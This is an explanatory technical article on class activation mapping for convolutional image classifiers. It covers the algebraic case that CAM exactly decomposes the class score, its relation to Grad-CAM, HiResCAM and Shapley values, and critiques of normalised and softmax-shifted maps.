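# Class Activation Mapping: how it explains image classifiers, and what upsampling and missing negative evidence do to the explanation

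## What a convolutional classifier computes and what an attribution map is meant to show

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. For a chosen class, such as "dog", it produces a heatmap over the image, with warm colours on the regions that contributed most to the network's score for that class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for one family of convolutional neural networks, and the name now also covers a large group of related methods. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse such maps, and still lists these methods among the most widely used visual explanations. Researchers disagree about what the heatmap means, and much of the disagreement concerns the last few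 layers of the network, which turn a coarse grid of numbers into a single score.

### From an image to a coarse grid

A digital colour image is an array of numbers with three channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this array through many layers, most of which perform convolutions. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes a convolution as sliding a small array of weights, the kernel, across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products to get one output value. The weights stay the same at every position, so a kernel that responds to a vertical edge will respond to one anywhere in the image.

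Each kernel outputs another grid, called a feature map, whose layout follows the input's. A layer applies many kernels, and each resulting feature map is one channel of the layer's output. Kernels in the next layer extend through all of these channels, so deeper channels can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

After the sum, most networks apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Each value in the resulting feature map therefore records how much of a pattern is present, from zero upward. If the last convolutional layer ends in a ReLU, any negative value in a class activation map must come from negative weights connecting channels to classes.

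The grids shrink as the image moves through the network. The stride is the distance the kernel travels between one position and the next, and a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height. Pooling layers also shrink the grid, by replacing each small window with its maximum or its average. Padding works the other way, adding a border of zeros around the input. For an input of width $i$, a kernel of width $k$, padding $p$ and stride $s$, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

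$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

For example, ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels as input. The first layer has 7 by 7 kernels, a stride of 2 and a border three zeros wide, so the formula gives a grid of 112 by 112. A pooling layer reduces this to 56 by 56, and later layers halve the width and height three more times, to 28, 14 and 7. In the 50-layer version, the number of channels rises from 64 after the first layer to 2,048 at the end. The network has then turned 50,176 pixel positions into 49 grid cells with 2,048 numbers each. If this grid were laid over the image, each cell would cover 32 by 32 pixels. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this decrease in resolution and increase in channels as common to all the architectures it has presented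 up to that point.

The last grid is 7 by 7 in some networks and a different size in others. Zhou and colleagues call this size the mapping resolution, and they found that their maps located objects better when it was higher. They therefore removed the final layers from several existing networks, which left grids of 14 by 14 for VGGnet and GoogLeNet and 13 by 13 for AlexNet. Each cell in a 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. Removing the layers also made classification less accurate. On ILSVRC, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, GoogLeNet's top guess was wrong for 35.0 percent of images, up from 31.9 percent.

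### From the grid to a class score

After the last convolutional layer, the network must turn the grid into one number per class. Older designs flatten all the cells of all the channels into one long vector and pass it through several fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight for every output. These layers give values from different positions in the grid different weights and mix them together. CAM requires a network that gets from the grid to the class scores in fewer steps.

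They begin with global average pooling (GAP), which replaces each feature map with its average over all cells. Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of channel $k$ at grid cell $(x,y)$, and $F_k$ is the pooled value of that channel. Zhou and colleagues define $F_k$ as the sum over the cells, which is just the average times a constant, the number of cells.

A linear layer then multiplies each pooled value by a weight and adds up the results:

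$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k.$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, also called the logit, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. Many networks also add a constant for each class, called the bias. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because they found it hardly affected classification. With 2,048 channels and 1,000 classes, the 50-layer ResNet has about two million such weights. A weight can be positive or negative, so a channel that responds to feathers might have a positive weight for "hen" and a negative one for "barbell".

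The last step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}.$$

If there are two classes with scores of 3 and 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 88 and 12 percent. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every class score is called a softmax shift, and it doesn't change any of the probabilities. Critics of CAM base much of their case on this property.

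Pooling discards position, so two images whose feature maps hold the same values in different places receive identical scores. The feature maps still contain the positions. CAM applies a class's weights to the feature maps before the averaging, which gives each grid cell its own signed number. These numbers form the raw map. Software then clips or rescales them and enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually by smooth interpolation between neighbouring cells. The result is the displayed map, and its differences from the raw map matter in almost every dispute about the method.

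### What attribution means

CAM is one of several feature attribution techniques. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) defines attribution as answering the question "how much does each pixel or visual feature contribute towards the model ..." An attribution map shows the answer. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) defines the map as an array that matches the size of the input, up to a resizing, so that a user can lay it over the image, and notes that others call it a saliency map or a heatmap.

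*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives a narrower definition, in which the map has values between 0 and 1 and higher values mark the regions that increase the model's score for a class. This scale does not give a distinct place to regions that lower the score. The definition also concerns the score of one class, while Kim and colleagues consider the prediction, which after softmax depends on the scores of all the classes.

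Someone looking at a heatmap for "wolf" may want to know where the wolf is, what in the image raised the score for "wolf", or what lowered it. These can be different parts of the image. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers deliberately built a set of images where the wolves always stood in snow and the huskies never did. The classifier they trained on it had good accuracy, but it labelled huskies in snow as wolves and wolves without snow as huskies. An explanation method then located the evidence in the background. For a photograph of a wolf in snow, a map of what raised this classifier's wolf score should therefore mark the snow, while a map of the wolf's location should mark the animal. If a patch of green grass in the photograph had lowered the score, neither map would show that.

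Such cases also occur in real data. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest radiographs that relied on the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart rather than on signs of disease in the lungs. A doctor who read such a system's heatmap as an outline of the disease would be badly misled, but an engineer could use it to see what the system had learned.

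An attribution map is faithful if it shows what the network used, whether or not that matches the object a person would outline. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, a heatmap that covers only the snow can be faithful even though it doesn't show where the wolf is. Eshghi and colleagues separate faithfulness, which is how much the highlighted evidence matters to the model's output, from localisation, which is how well that evidence overlaps with boxes, masks or expert annotations.

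Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish attribution from weakly supervised localisation, the task of finding an object's position with a model trained only on image-level labels. Attribution is meant to identify the often small cues that distinguish a class, while localisation requires the whole extent of the object. They observe that researchers have nonetheless used CAM for both tasks without modification. Zhou and colleagues already did so when they introduced CAM. They present their maps as showing the regions the network used to identify a category, and they also draw boxes around the highlighted areas and score them against the true position of the object. In their examples, the map for "briard", a breed of dog, highlights the head, and the map for "barbell" highlights the plates. The network may well have relied on those parts, but they are only part of each object.

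Negative evidence, meaning image content that lowers the score for a class, has received relatively little attention. The raw map can show it because the map's values can be negative. The displayed map usually can't, because clipping sets every negative value to zero, and rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 hides which values were negative. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) point out that users nearly always see the enlarged overlay and not the small grid behind it. Their paper is mainly about Grad-CAM, a later method that extends CAM to networks without GAP, but the observation applies equally to CAM. They also state the usual interpretation of such an overlay, which is that the network used the highlighted areas for its prediction.

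### Where the method came from

Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) introduced global average pooling (GAP) in *Network In Network*, mainly to reduce overfitting, where a classifier fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. GAP replaced the fully connected layers at the end of the classifier, which tend to overfit. Their network produced one feature map per class, averaged each map, and fed the averages into softmax with no linear layer in between. They described the pooling as a "structural regularizer". On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the test error was 10.41 percent with GAP, 11.59 percent with a fully connected layer, and 10.88 percent with a fully connected layer and dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. They remarked in passing that GAP made the feature maps easy to interpret as maps of confidence in each category.

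Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015) studied localisation in *Is object localization for free?*, first released as a technical report in June 2014. They trained a network on cluttered scenes labelled only with the objects they contained. The network scored every class at many positions in the image and kept the highest score for each class, which is called global max pooling. The position of that maximum roughly predicted where the object was, but not how far it extended. They noted that nothing guarantees the maximum will fall on the object.

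Zhou and colleagues published CAM in December 2015. They presented as new the observation that GAP could be used for accurate localisation, but did not claim to have invented GAP. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they placed a linear layer after the pooling so that every class could use all the channels. They preferred average pooling because an average benefits from every part of an object the network can find, while a maximum depends only on the single best part. To check this, they trained GoogLeNet with each type of pooling. The two versions classified images almost equally well, but the localisation error, counted over the network's five best guesses, was 43.0 percent with average pooling and 45.3 percent with max pooling. This supports their intuition but doesn't prove it, since the gap is modest and comes from one architecture.

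### Two positions on what the map means

Some researchers treat a class activation map as an exact account of the class score. Zhou and colleagues hold that the value at each grid cell directly indicates how much the activation there matters for the classification, and that enlarging the map to the size of the image identifies the relevant regions. Draelos and Carin make a stricter claim for their own method, HiResCAM. They say it is guaranteed to highlight the locations that increase the class score in any network that ends in a single fully connected layer. They also show that HiResCAM and CAM produce the same explanation on networks with global average pooling (GAP). They call enlarging the map "an acceptable step", arguing that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships.

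Kim and colleagues argue instead that the values in the displayed map have no clear meaning. They tried to describe one in words and judged the result "hardly communicable even to experts". They object to the clipping and rescaling, which are not part of the network's training or prediction, and to the use of scores that can be shifted arbitrarily without changing the softmax probabilities. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) applies the objection about shifts to the raw map as well, and argues that the signs of the weights therefore have no fixed meaning. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) extends the objection to HiResCAM and proposes contrastive maps, which explain why a model favours one class over another. Enlarging the map is also open to doubt, since colouring a block of pixels according to one grid cell assumes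 that the cell's value reflects only those pixels.

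## The case that CAM shows exactly what produced the score

The argument that a class activation map is exact is purely algebraic. It holds for every image and class, provided that the network ends in global average pooling (GAP) followed by one linear layer. In such a network, the class score is a sum of many small terms, and the raw map contains the same terms, summed separately for each cell.

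### Rearranging the score

The linear layer computes $S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$. Zhou and colleagues pool by sums, so $F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$. A channel's weight is the same at every position, so one can multiply each cell's value by it before adding up the cells:

$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_{x,y} w_k^c\, f_k(x,y).$$

A finite list of numbers has the same total in whatever order one adds it, so the two sums can change places:

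$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} \Bigl( \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y) \Bigr).$$

The sum in brackets is the raw map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y).$$

For one image and one class, we can arrange the products $w_k^c f_k(x,y)$ in a table with a row for each channel and a column for each grid cell. For the 50-layer ResNet, the table has 2,048 rows and 49 columns. The network and CAM both use every entry exactly once. The network in effect adds along each row and then adds up the row totals, while CAM only adds down each column, which leaves one number per cell.

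If the network uses average pooling, the score is the average of the raw map over its cells instead of the sum. This changes the map's scale but not its pattern. The derivation does not use softmax, and Zhou and colleagues note that the technique works equally well for regression and other training losses.

### A network with two channels

Take a grid of 2 by 2 cells and two channels, with these feature maps:

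$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Channel 1 might respond to a dog's muzzle in the top left corner and channel 2 to grass along the bottom. Class A has weights of 1 and −0.5 for the two channels, and class B has weights of −0.25 and 0.25.

Each channel sums to 4. The score for class A is therefore $1 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 4 = 2$, and the score for class B is $-0.25 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 4 = 0$. Softmax gives class A a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, or about 0.88.

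Applying the same weights to the feature maps before pooling gives the raw maps:

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The values in $M_A$ add up to 2 and those in $M_B$ add up to 0, which are the two scores.

Both maps have negative values. The bottom row lowered the score for A by 2, and the top left cell lowered the score for B by 1. The raw map for B has positive and negative evidence that cancel, so its score of 0 doesn't mean the image held nothing relevant to that class. If software clips the negative values of $M_A$ before displaying it, only the top left cell remains, and its value of 4 is twice the score the map is supposed to explain.

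A map needs more than the right total to be a good account of the score, since a map with 0.5 in all four cells also adds up to 2. Each value in $M_A$ also depends only on the features in its own cell, and equals the amount by which the score for A would fall without them. Setting both channels to zero in the top left cell lowers the score for A by 4, from 2 to −2, and raises the score for B from 0 to 1, so the network would now choose B. Setting them to zero only in the bottom left cell raises the score for A from 2 to 3.

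Draelos and Carin compare CAM with ordinary regression. In a model $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the products $w_1 x_1$ and $w_2 x_2$ explain the prediction for a particular case exactly. In their view, the convolutional layers extract features and the final layer is a regression on those features, so the same kind of explanation is available for an image.

### The bias term

If the linear layer has a bias $b_c$, the score becomes

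$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y),$$

and the raw map falls short of it by $b_c$. Zhou and colleagues' networks have no bias, but most pretrained ones do.

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applies the whole linear layer, including the bias, at every cell. Each cell then has a score for every class, and the image's score for a class is exactly the average of the cells' scores for that class. If pooling sums the cells instead of averaging them, the equivalent is to give each cell an equal share of the bias.

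That restores the total, but it can change the signs. Suppose class A had a bias of 6 in the example, for a score of 8. Each cell would receive 1.5, and the map would become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All the values are now positive, although the features in the bottom row still lower the score by 2. The empty top right cell has a value of 1.5. Since the bias is the same for every image, it seems better to leave it out of the map and report it separately. Draelos and Carin do this, describing their maps as accounting for the "input-specific part of the class score". Strictly speaking, the raw map adds up to the score minus the bias.

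### The map as a layer of the network

A 1 by 1 convolution has a kernel that covers a single cell across all channels. If the kernel's weights are $w_k^c$, its output is $M_c$, so one such layer with a kernel per class produces the raw maps for all classes at once.

In the supplement to their paper, Kim and colleagues use the distributive law to prove that pooling followed by a linear layer is the same function as a 1 by 1 convolution followed by pooling. We can therefore describe an ordinary ResNet as a network that computes a raw map for every class and averages each map to get that class's score. Lin, Chen and Yan had already built a network in this form in 2013, with one feature map per class and no linear layer after the pooling.

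Critics often class CAM among the "post-hoc" methods, which construct an explanation after the network has made its prediction. The equivalence weakens that criticism because the raw maps are a valid intermediate step in calculating the score. The usual software never stores these maps, but a programmer can reorder the last two layers to produce them without changing any prediction.

*Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) builds classifiers in this second form for medical images. It removes the pooling layer, replaces the fully connected layers with a 1 by 1 convolution, and averages the resulting "evidence maps" just before softmax. The standard and modified versions of a ResNet-50 were equally accurate on photographs of the retina (89.9 percent) and on cross-sectional scans of the retina (99.4 percent). On chest X-rays, the modified version was slightly less accurate, at 94.2 percent against 95.3.

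For ResNet-50, Berens overstates how far these maps break with CAM, whose maps the paper calls heuristic. Kim and colleagues proved that the two forms can represent exactly the same functions, so CAM would recover the same maps from the usual form, and the small differences in accuracy presumably come from training. The design does change VGG-16, whose original classifier has several fully connected layers. It also allows a penalty on the maps during training, which pushes weak values towards zero.

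The maps from this study also show that negative values are common outside toy examples. When Berens trained the ResNet-50 without the penalty, an average of only 27 percent of the values in its maps were positive for retinal photographs with signs of disease. With the penalty, the average was 55 percent.

### Why the pooling is an average

Zhou and colleagues prefer average pooling to max pooling because of what each rewards during training. Suppose a channel has a value of 4 at the cell with a dog's head and 0 at three cells with its body. If the network learns to respond to the body too, with a value of 2 in each of those three cells, the sum rises from 4 to 10 while the maximum stays at 4, so the change affects the score only with average pooling.

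One of Karjauv's experiments fits this reasoning. It used artificial images with three to five geometric symbols each, and each training label named one of the symbols, chosen at random. No classifier could predict the label for much more than 26 percent of such images, because nothing in the image indicates which symbol the label names. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached about that level. When Karjauv applied its linear layer to single cells, the layer assigned 94 percent of the cells on symbols to a class that was present in the image, so training on one label per image had not confined the network to one symbol. The experiment had no max-pooled network for comparison, so it supports only half of Zhou and colleagues' argument.

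A second reason to prefer average pooling is that the exchange of sums depends on it. In the two-channel example, max pooling would give pooled values of 4 and 2 and a score for A of $4 - 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. The values of $M_A$ still add up to 2, and their maximum is 4, so neither matches the score. An exact account of the score would have to credit 4 to the top left cell and −1 to one of the two bottom cells, which tie for the maximum in the second channel.

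Averaging can cause classification errors. Karjauv treats GAP as a form of multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole bag of items without specifying which items justify it. If a small object fills one or two cells, its strong scores are averaged with dozens of weak or competing ones. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, ResNet-50's top prediction was correct for 7.2 percent of images, but the correct class had the highest score in at least one grid cell for 38.9 percent. The second figure allows the network many attempts per image, so the gap overstates how often averaging causes the error.

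The map is still exact when strong evidence is diluted. If one cell strongly favours the correct class but the rest of the grid outweighs it, the raw map has one large positive value among many small or negative ones, and these values produce the low score.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Using CAM on VGG-16 requires replacing the network's final layers and retraining it, which raised its top-1 error rate from 30.4 to 33.4 percent. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues proposed a way to get channel weights from any convolutional classifier without retraining it.

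Their method uses the gradient $\partial S_c / \partial f_k(x,y)$, the rate at which the class score changes when the value of channel $k$ at one cell changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies it in one backward pass. For a grid of $N$ cells, Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each channel and uses the result as that channel's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k \right).$$

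Selvaraju and colleagues add the ReLU to show only features with a positive influence on the class. Draelos and Carin write the formula without it and treat clipping negative values as part of the display. The comparison below also omits the ReLU because it concerns raw maps.

HiResCAM skips the averaging. It multiplies each feature value by the gradient at the same cell and then adds over the channels:

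$$L_c^{\text{HiResCAM}}(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y).$$

For a network with GAP and one linear layer, the two methods agree with each other and with CAM. With pooling by averages, the score is

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y),$$

apart from any bias. Raising $f_k(x,y)$ by one unit raises the score by $w_k^c / N$, whichever cell it is. The gradient of a channel is thus the same number at every position. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha_k^c$ is also $w_k^c/N$, and both methods give the map $M_c / N$. The factor $1/N$ disappears when software rescales the map for display, and if the network pools by sums it never appears.

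Draelos and Carin concluded that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical explanations for ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet when Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are applied at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues had already proved the part of this result that relates Grad-CAM to CAM. On these networks, running Grad-CAM at that layer without clipping negative values gives the exact decomposition of the score, up to a constant factor and the bias.

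### Where averaging the gradients goes wrong

Some networks flatten the last grid and pass it straight to a single fully connected layer. Each cell then has its own weight, $w_k^c(x,y)$, and the score without its bias is

$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_{x,y} w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y).$$

The gradient at a cell is now the weight for that cell, so HiResCAM multiplies each feature by the weight the network applied to it. Its values still add up to the score. Grad-CAM instead replaces all the weights of a channel with their average.

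A single channel is enough to show the difference. Let its feature map and its weights for some class be

$$f = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 2 = 4$. The average weight is 0.5, and the two methods give

$$L^{\text{HiResCAM}} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

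HiResCAM's values add up to 4, while Grad-CAM's add up to 2. Grad-CAM also gives the bottom right cell, which lowered the score, the same positive value as the top left cell.

The error is larger if the two zero weights are changed to −4. The features at those cells are zero, so the score remains 4 and the HiResCAM map doesn't change. But the average weight is now −1.5, so Grad-CAM assigns −3 to both of the active cells. Clipping negative values to zero would then leave the heatmap blank, even though the class score is 4.

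Draelos and Carin measured the discrepancy on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without GAP, so that the methods would no longer produce the same map. They compared each map with the terms of the class score at each location. Grad-CAM's average distance from these terms ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across classes and networks. HiResCAM's was always zero, which follows from the definitions. The Grad-CAM results show that the averaging makes a difference in trained networks as well as in constructed examples.

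The paper also gives examples from chest CT scans in which a network had predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the chest wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might conclude that the network was relying on the wrong organ.

Neither method has such a guarantee if the network has several fully connected layers with nonlinear steps between them. Suppose a network adds the values of two cells, subtracts 3, and replaces a negative result with zero. If both cells have a value of 2, the score is 1. Either cell alone would have produced a score of zero, so the calculation doesn't show how much each contributed. The gradient at each cell is 1, so HiResCAM assigns 2 to each, for a total of 4 instead of 1. Karjauv has the same reservation about applying a nonlinear classifier cell by cell, because the local scores can still be computed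 but no longer decompose the score for the image. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network built for it or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer.

### A fair division of the score

Game theory's standard answer to the problem of the two cells is the Shapley value, which divides the payoff of a joint effort among the players. Each player's share is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. With the two cells, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each cell's share is 0.5.

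This is the only division that meets all four of the following conditions. A player who never changes the payoff receives nothing. Players who always make the same difference receive the same share. The shares add up to the payoff with everyone present minus the payoff with no one present. If one payoff is a weighted sum of two others, the shares combine in the same way.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, applies Shapley values to class activation maps. The players are the grid cells, each with the values of all its channels, and the payoff is an output of the network, such as the class score. An absent cell has all its features set to zero. Cai approximates the payoff with a linear function and shows that HiResCAM assigns each cell its Shapley value for that approximation. Grad-CAM does so only when the gradients within each channel are all equal.

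The approximation is exact for CAM because, in a network with GAP and one linear layer, the class score is a linear function of the features in the last grid. A cell adds $M_c(x,y)$ to the score no matter which cells joined before it, so its Shapley value is $M_c(x,y)$. In the two-channel example, the top left cell adds 4 to the class A score in every order. Cai calls CAM an "optimal" explainer in this setting, meaning that the map is a fair division of the score and applies a single weight to each channel, which preserves the channel's spatial pattern.

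Where the algebra holds, this account adds little to it, but it resolves two open questions. It rules out the map with 0.5 in every cell, because the top right cell has no active features and should receive zero. It also justifies leaving out the bias, which is the payoff when no cells are present. On negative values, Cai states explicitly that some areas may count against the prediction, and suggests that the original explanation is the map before clipping.

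The result depends on how the game is defined. The game removes a cell by setting its features to zero, but removing that part of the photograph would also change the features in neighbouring cells. The linear approximation can also be poor for networks with more complicated final layers. In the earlier example, it gives each cell 2, while the true Shapley value is 0.5. Cai's ShapleyCAM corrects for the function's curvature, but the function in that example has no curvature on either side of its bend, so the correction would be zero.

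### What the guarantee covers

The identity relates the features in the last grid to the score for one class before softmax, but not to the probability. If class B in the two-channel example had a score of 4, the raw map $M_A$ would be unchanged and still add up to 2, but the probability of A would fall from 0.88 to 0.12.

One might hope to get an exact map of the probability by taking the gradient of $P_c$ in place of $S_c$. Cai derives the result for Grad-CAM. In a network with GAP by sums, and before any clipping, it is

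$$P_c \sum_{j \neq c} P_j \left( M_c - M_j \right).$$

The map for one class now includes the maps of all the others. For class A in the example it comes to about

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.52 & 0 \\ -0.16 & -0.16 \end{pmatrix},$$

which adds up to 0.21. That is neither the probability of 0.88 nor the 0.38 by which it exceeds the probability with no active features. Softmax is not linear, so the terms no longer add up. The map also fades as the network becomes more certain, because the probabilities of the other classes approach zero. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The map based on the probability failed to highlight the animal, and the map based on the class score succeeded.

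The identity also doesn't extend to the pixels. It starts from the 4 in the top left corner of $f_1$ and doesn't show which parts of the photograph produced that value. Draelos and Carin state their guarantee in terms of locations within the image, but every quantity in their proof belongs to the last grid. Moving from the grid to the image requires a further assumption about what each cell responds to.

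That assumption can fail even when the algebra holds. Karjauv also examined Swin, a transformer whose attention layers pass information between different parts of the image before the final pooling. Its class score is still exactly the average of the cell scores. Yet for 89.2 percent of ImageNet photographs, the correct class scored highest in at least one cell outside the box around the object. When Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to 35.8 percent. Covering part of a photograph can disturb a network in other ways, but so large a drop suggests that many background cells contained evidence from the object.

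## The case that the displayed values have no clear meaning

The decomposition of the class score holds for the raw map, but users see a rescaled and enlarged version. Kim and colleagues accept that many convolutional networks make predictions by adding up signals from different locations, but they object that the numbers in the heatmap do not correspond to anything the network computes.

### Rescaling the raw map

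Software usually rescales the raw map in one of two ways. Max normalisation sets negative values to zero and divides by the largest value. Min-max normalisation subtracts the smallest value and divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest. In the two-channel network, the raw map for class A had 4 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right and −1 in both bottom cells. The two methods turn it into

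$$\text{max: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{min-max: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top right cell has no active features and contributed nothing to the score. Its displayed value is 0.2 only because the bottom row lowered the score, so a viewer would see a faint glow where there was no evidence.

Kim and colleagues' best attempt to describe a displayed value was roughly "the feature value at this location, before pooling and softmax, relative to the largest such value in the image". That description is hard to turn into a statement about the prediction. The strongest cell gets a value of 1 in every image, even those where the network detected very little.

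The displayed map still carries some information. Both methods preserve the ranking of the cells, except that max normalisation sets all negative values to zero. Max normalisation also preserves the ratios between positive values, so a cell at 0.5 contributed half as much as the strongest cell. Min-max normalisation loses these ratios unless the smallest raw value is zero. With either method, a viewer can see which regions ranked highest but not how much of the score they account for.

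### Three axioms

Kim and colleagues also check the displayed map against three conditions from earlier work on attribution, which they call axioms:

- **Completeness:** the values in a map add up to the output that the map explains.
- **Sensitivity:** a location has a non-zero value if altering the input there changes the output, and a value of zero if it doesn't.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same maps, however differently they are built.

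They take the output to be the probability of the class, which is 0.88 in the example. The displayed values add up to 1 with max normalisation and 1.2 with min-max, so neither satisfies completeness. The raw map adds up to 2, which is the class score, not the probability. A defender of CAM can therefore satisfy completeness by showing the raw map and claiming to explain only the score. But a score means little by itself, since the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes.

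The displayed map violates sensitivity in both directions. The bottom left cell has a displayed value of 0, although removing its features would raise the score for A. The top right cell has no features to remove, yet min-max normalisation gives it 0.2. The raw map has −1 and 0 in these cells, as the axiom requires. This comparison assumes that "altering" a cell means setting its features to zero. Without a reference point like zero, the raw map would violate the axiom too, because adding a feature to the empty cell would change the score.

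The raw map can also fail sensitivity if the output is the probability. If a channel has the same weight for every class, its features change all the scores equally and so do not affect the probabilities, but they still give the raw map non-zero values.

To test implementation invariance, Kim and colleagues add the same constant to the values for every class. Softmax cancels the constant, so the predictions stay the same, but the map changes. Adding 1 to every cell in the example gives class A a raw map of 5 and 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. After max normalisation, the top right cell is 0.2 instead of 0. Kim and colleagues concede that min-max normalisation solves this particular problem, because it subtracts the constant. Leaving the bias out of the map also solves it, since adding a constant to every cell only changes the bias. But Oh and Noh describe a shift that neither fix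 can remove.

### Different maps for the same predictions

Oh and Noh change the weights of one channel. They add a constant $\Delta$ to the weight of channel $i$ for every class, so that $w_i^c$ becomes $w_i^c + \Delta$, and leave the other channels alone. Each class score becomes

$$S_c' = S_c + \Delta F_i.$$

The extra term is the same for every class, so this is a softmax shift. Every exponential in the softmax formula gains the same factor, which cancels:

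$$P_c' = \frac{\exp(S_c)\exp(\Delta F_i)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)\exp(\Delta F_i)} = P_c.$$

This works for every image, even though $F_i$ varies from one image to the next. The raw map, however, becomes

$$M_c'(x,y) = M_c(x,y) + \Delta f_i(x,y),$$

so it changes wherever channel $i$ is active.

In the two-channel example, channel 2 responds to grass and has weights of −0.5 for class A and 0.25 for class B. Adding 1 to both gives 0.5 and 1.25. The scores rise from 2 and 0 to 6 and 4, and the probability of A is still 0.88. The new raw maps are

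$$M_A' = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B' = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 2.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row of the map for A has changed sign, so the grass now counts in favour of A instead of against it, even though the two networks give identical probabilities for every image. Min-max normalisation doesn't undo the change. The normalised value of the bottom cells rises from 0 to 0.25, and that of the top right cell falls from 0.2 to 0.

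A large enough negative shift can erase a heatmap. Subtracting 5 from both weights of channel 1 in the original network changes the top left cell from 4 to −16. This leaves no positive cells, so clipping produces a blank image, but the probability of A is still 0.88. Oh and Noh treat changes of brightness and changes of sign as separate distortions, but both follow from the same equation.

The algebra in favour of CAM does not help here, because it holds for both networks. $M_A$ sums to 2 and $M_A'$ sums to 6, and each sum is the correct score for its network. The shift does not change the difference between two classes' maps. $M_A - M_B$ is 5 in the top left cell and −1.5 in the bottom cells both before and after the shift. This is the reason for the contrastive maps mentioned earlier.

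Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) had already made a more general version of this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They add the same function of the image to every class score, which leaves the training loss unchanged. Since the function can be anything, the gradients of the scores can change arbitrarily.

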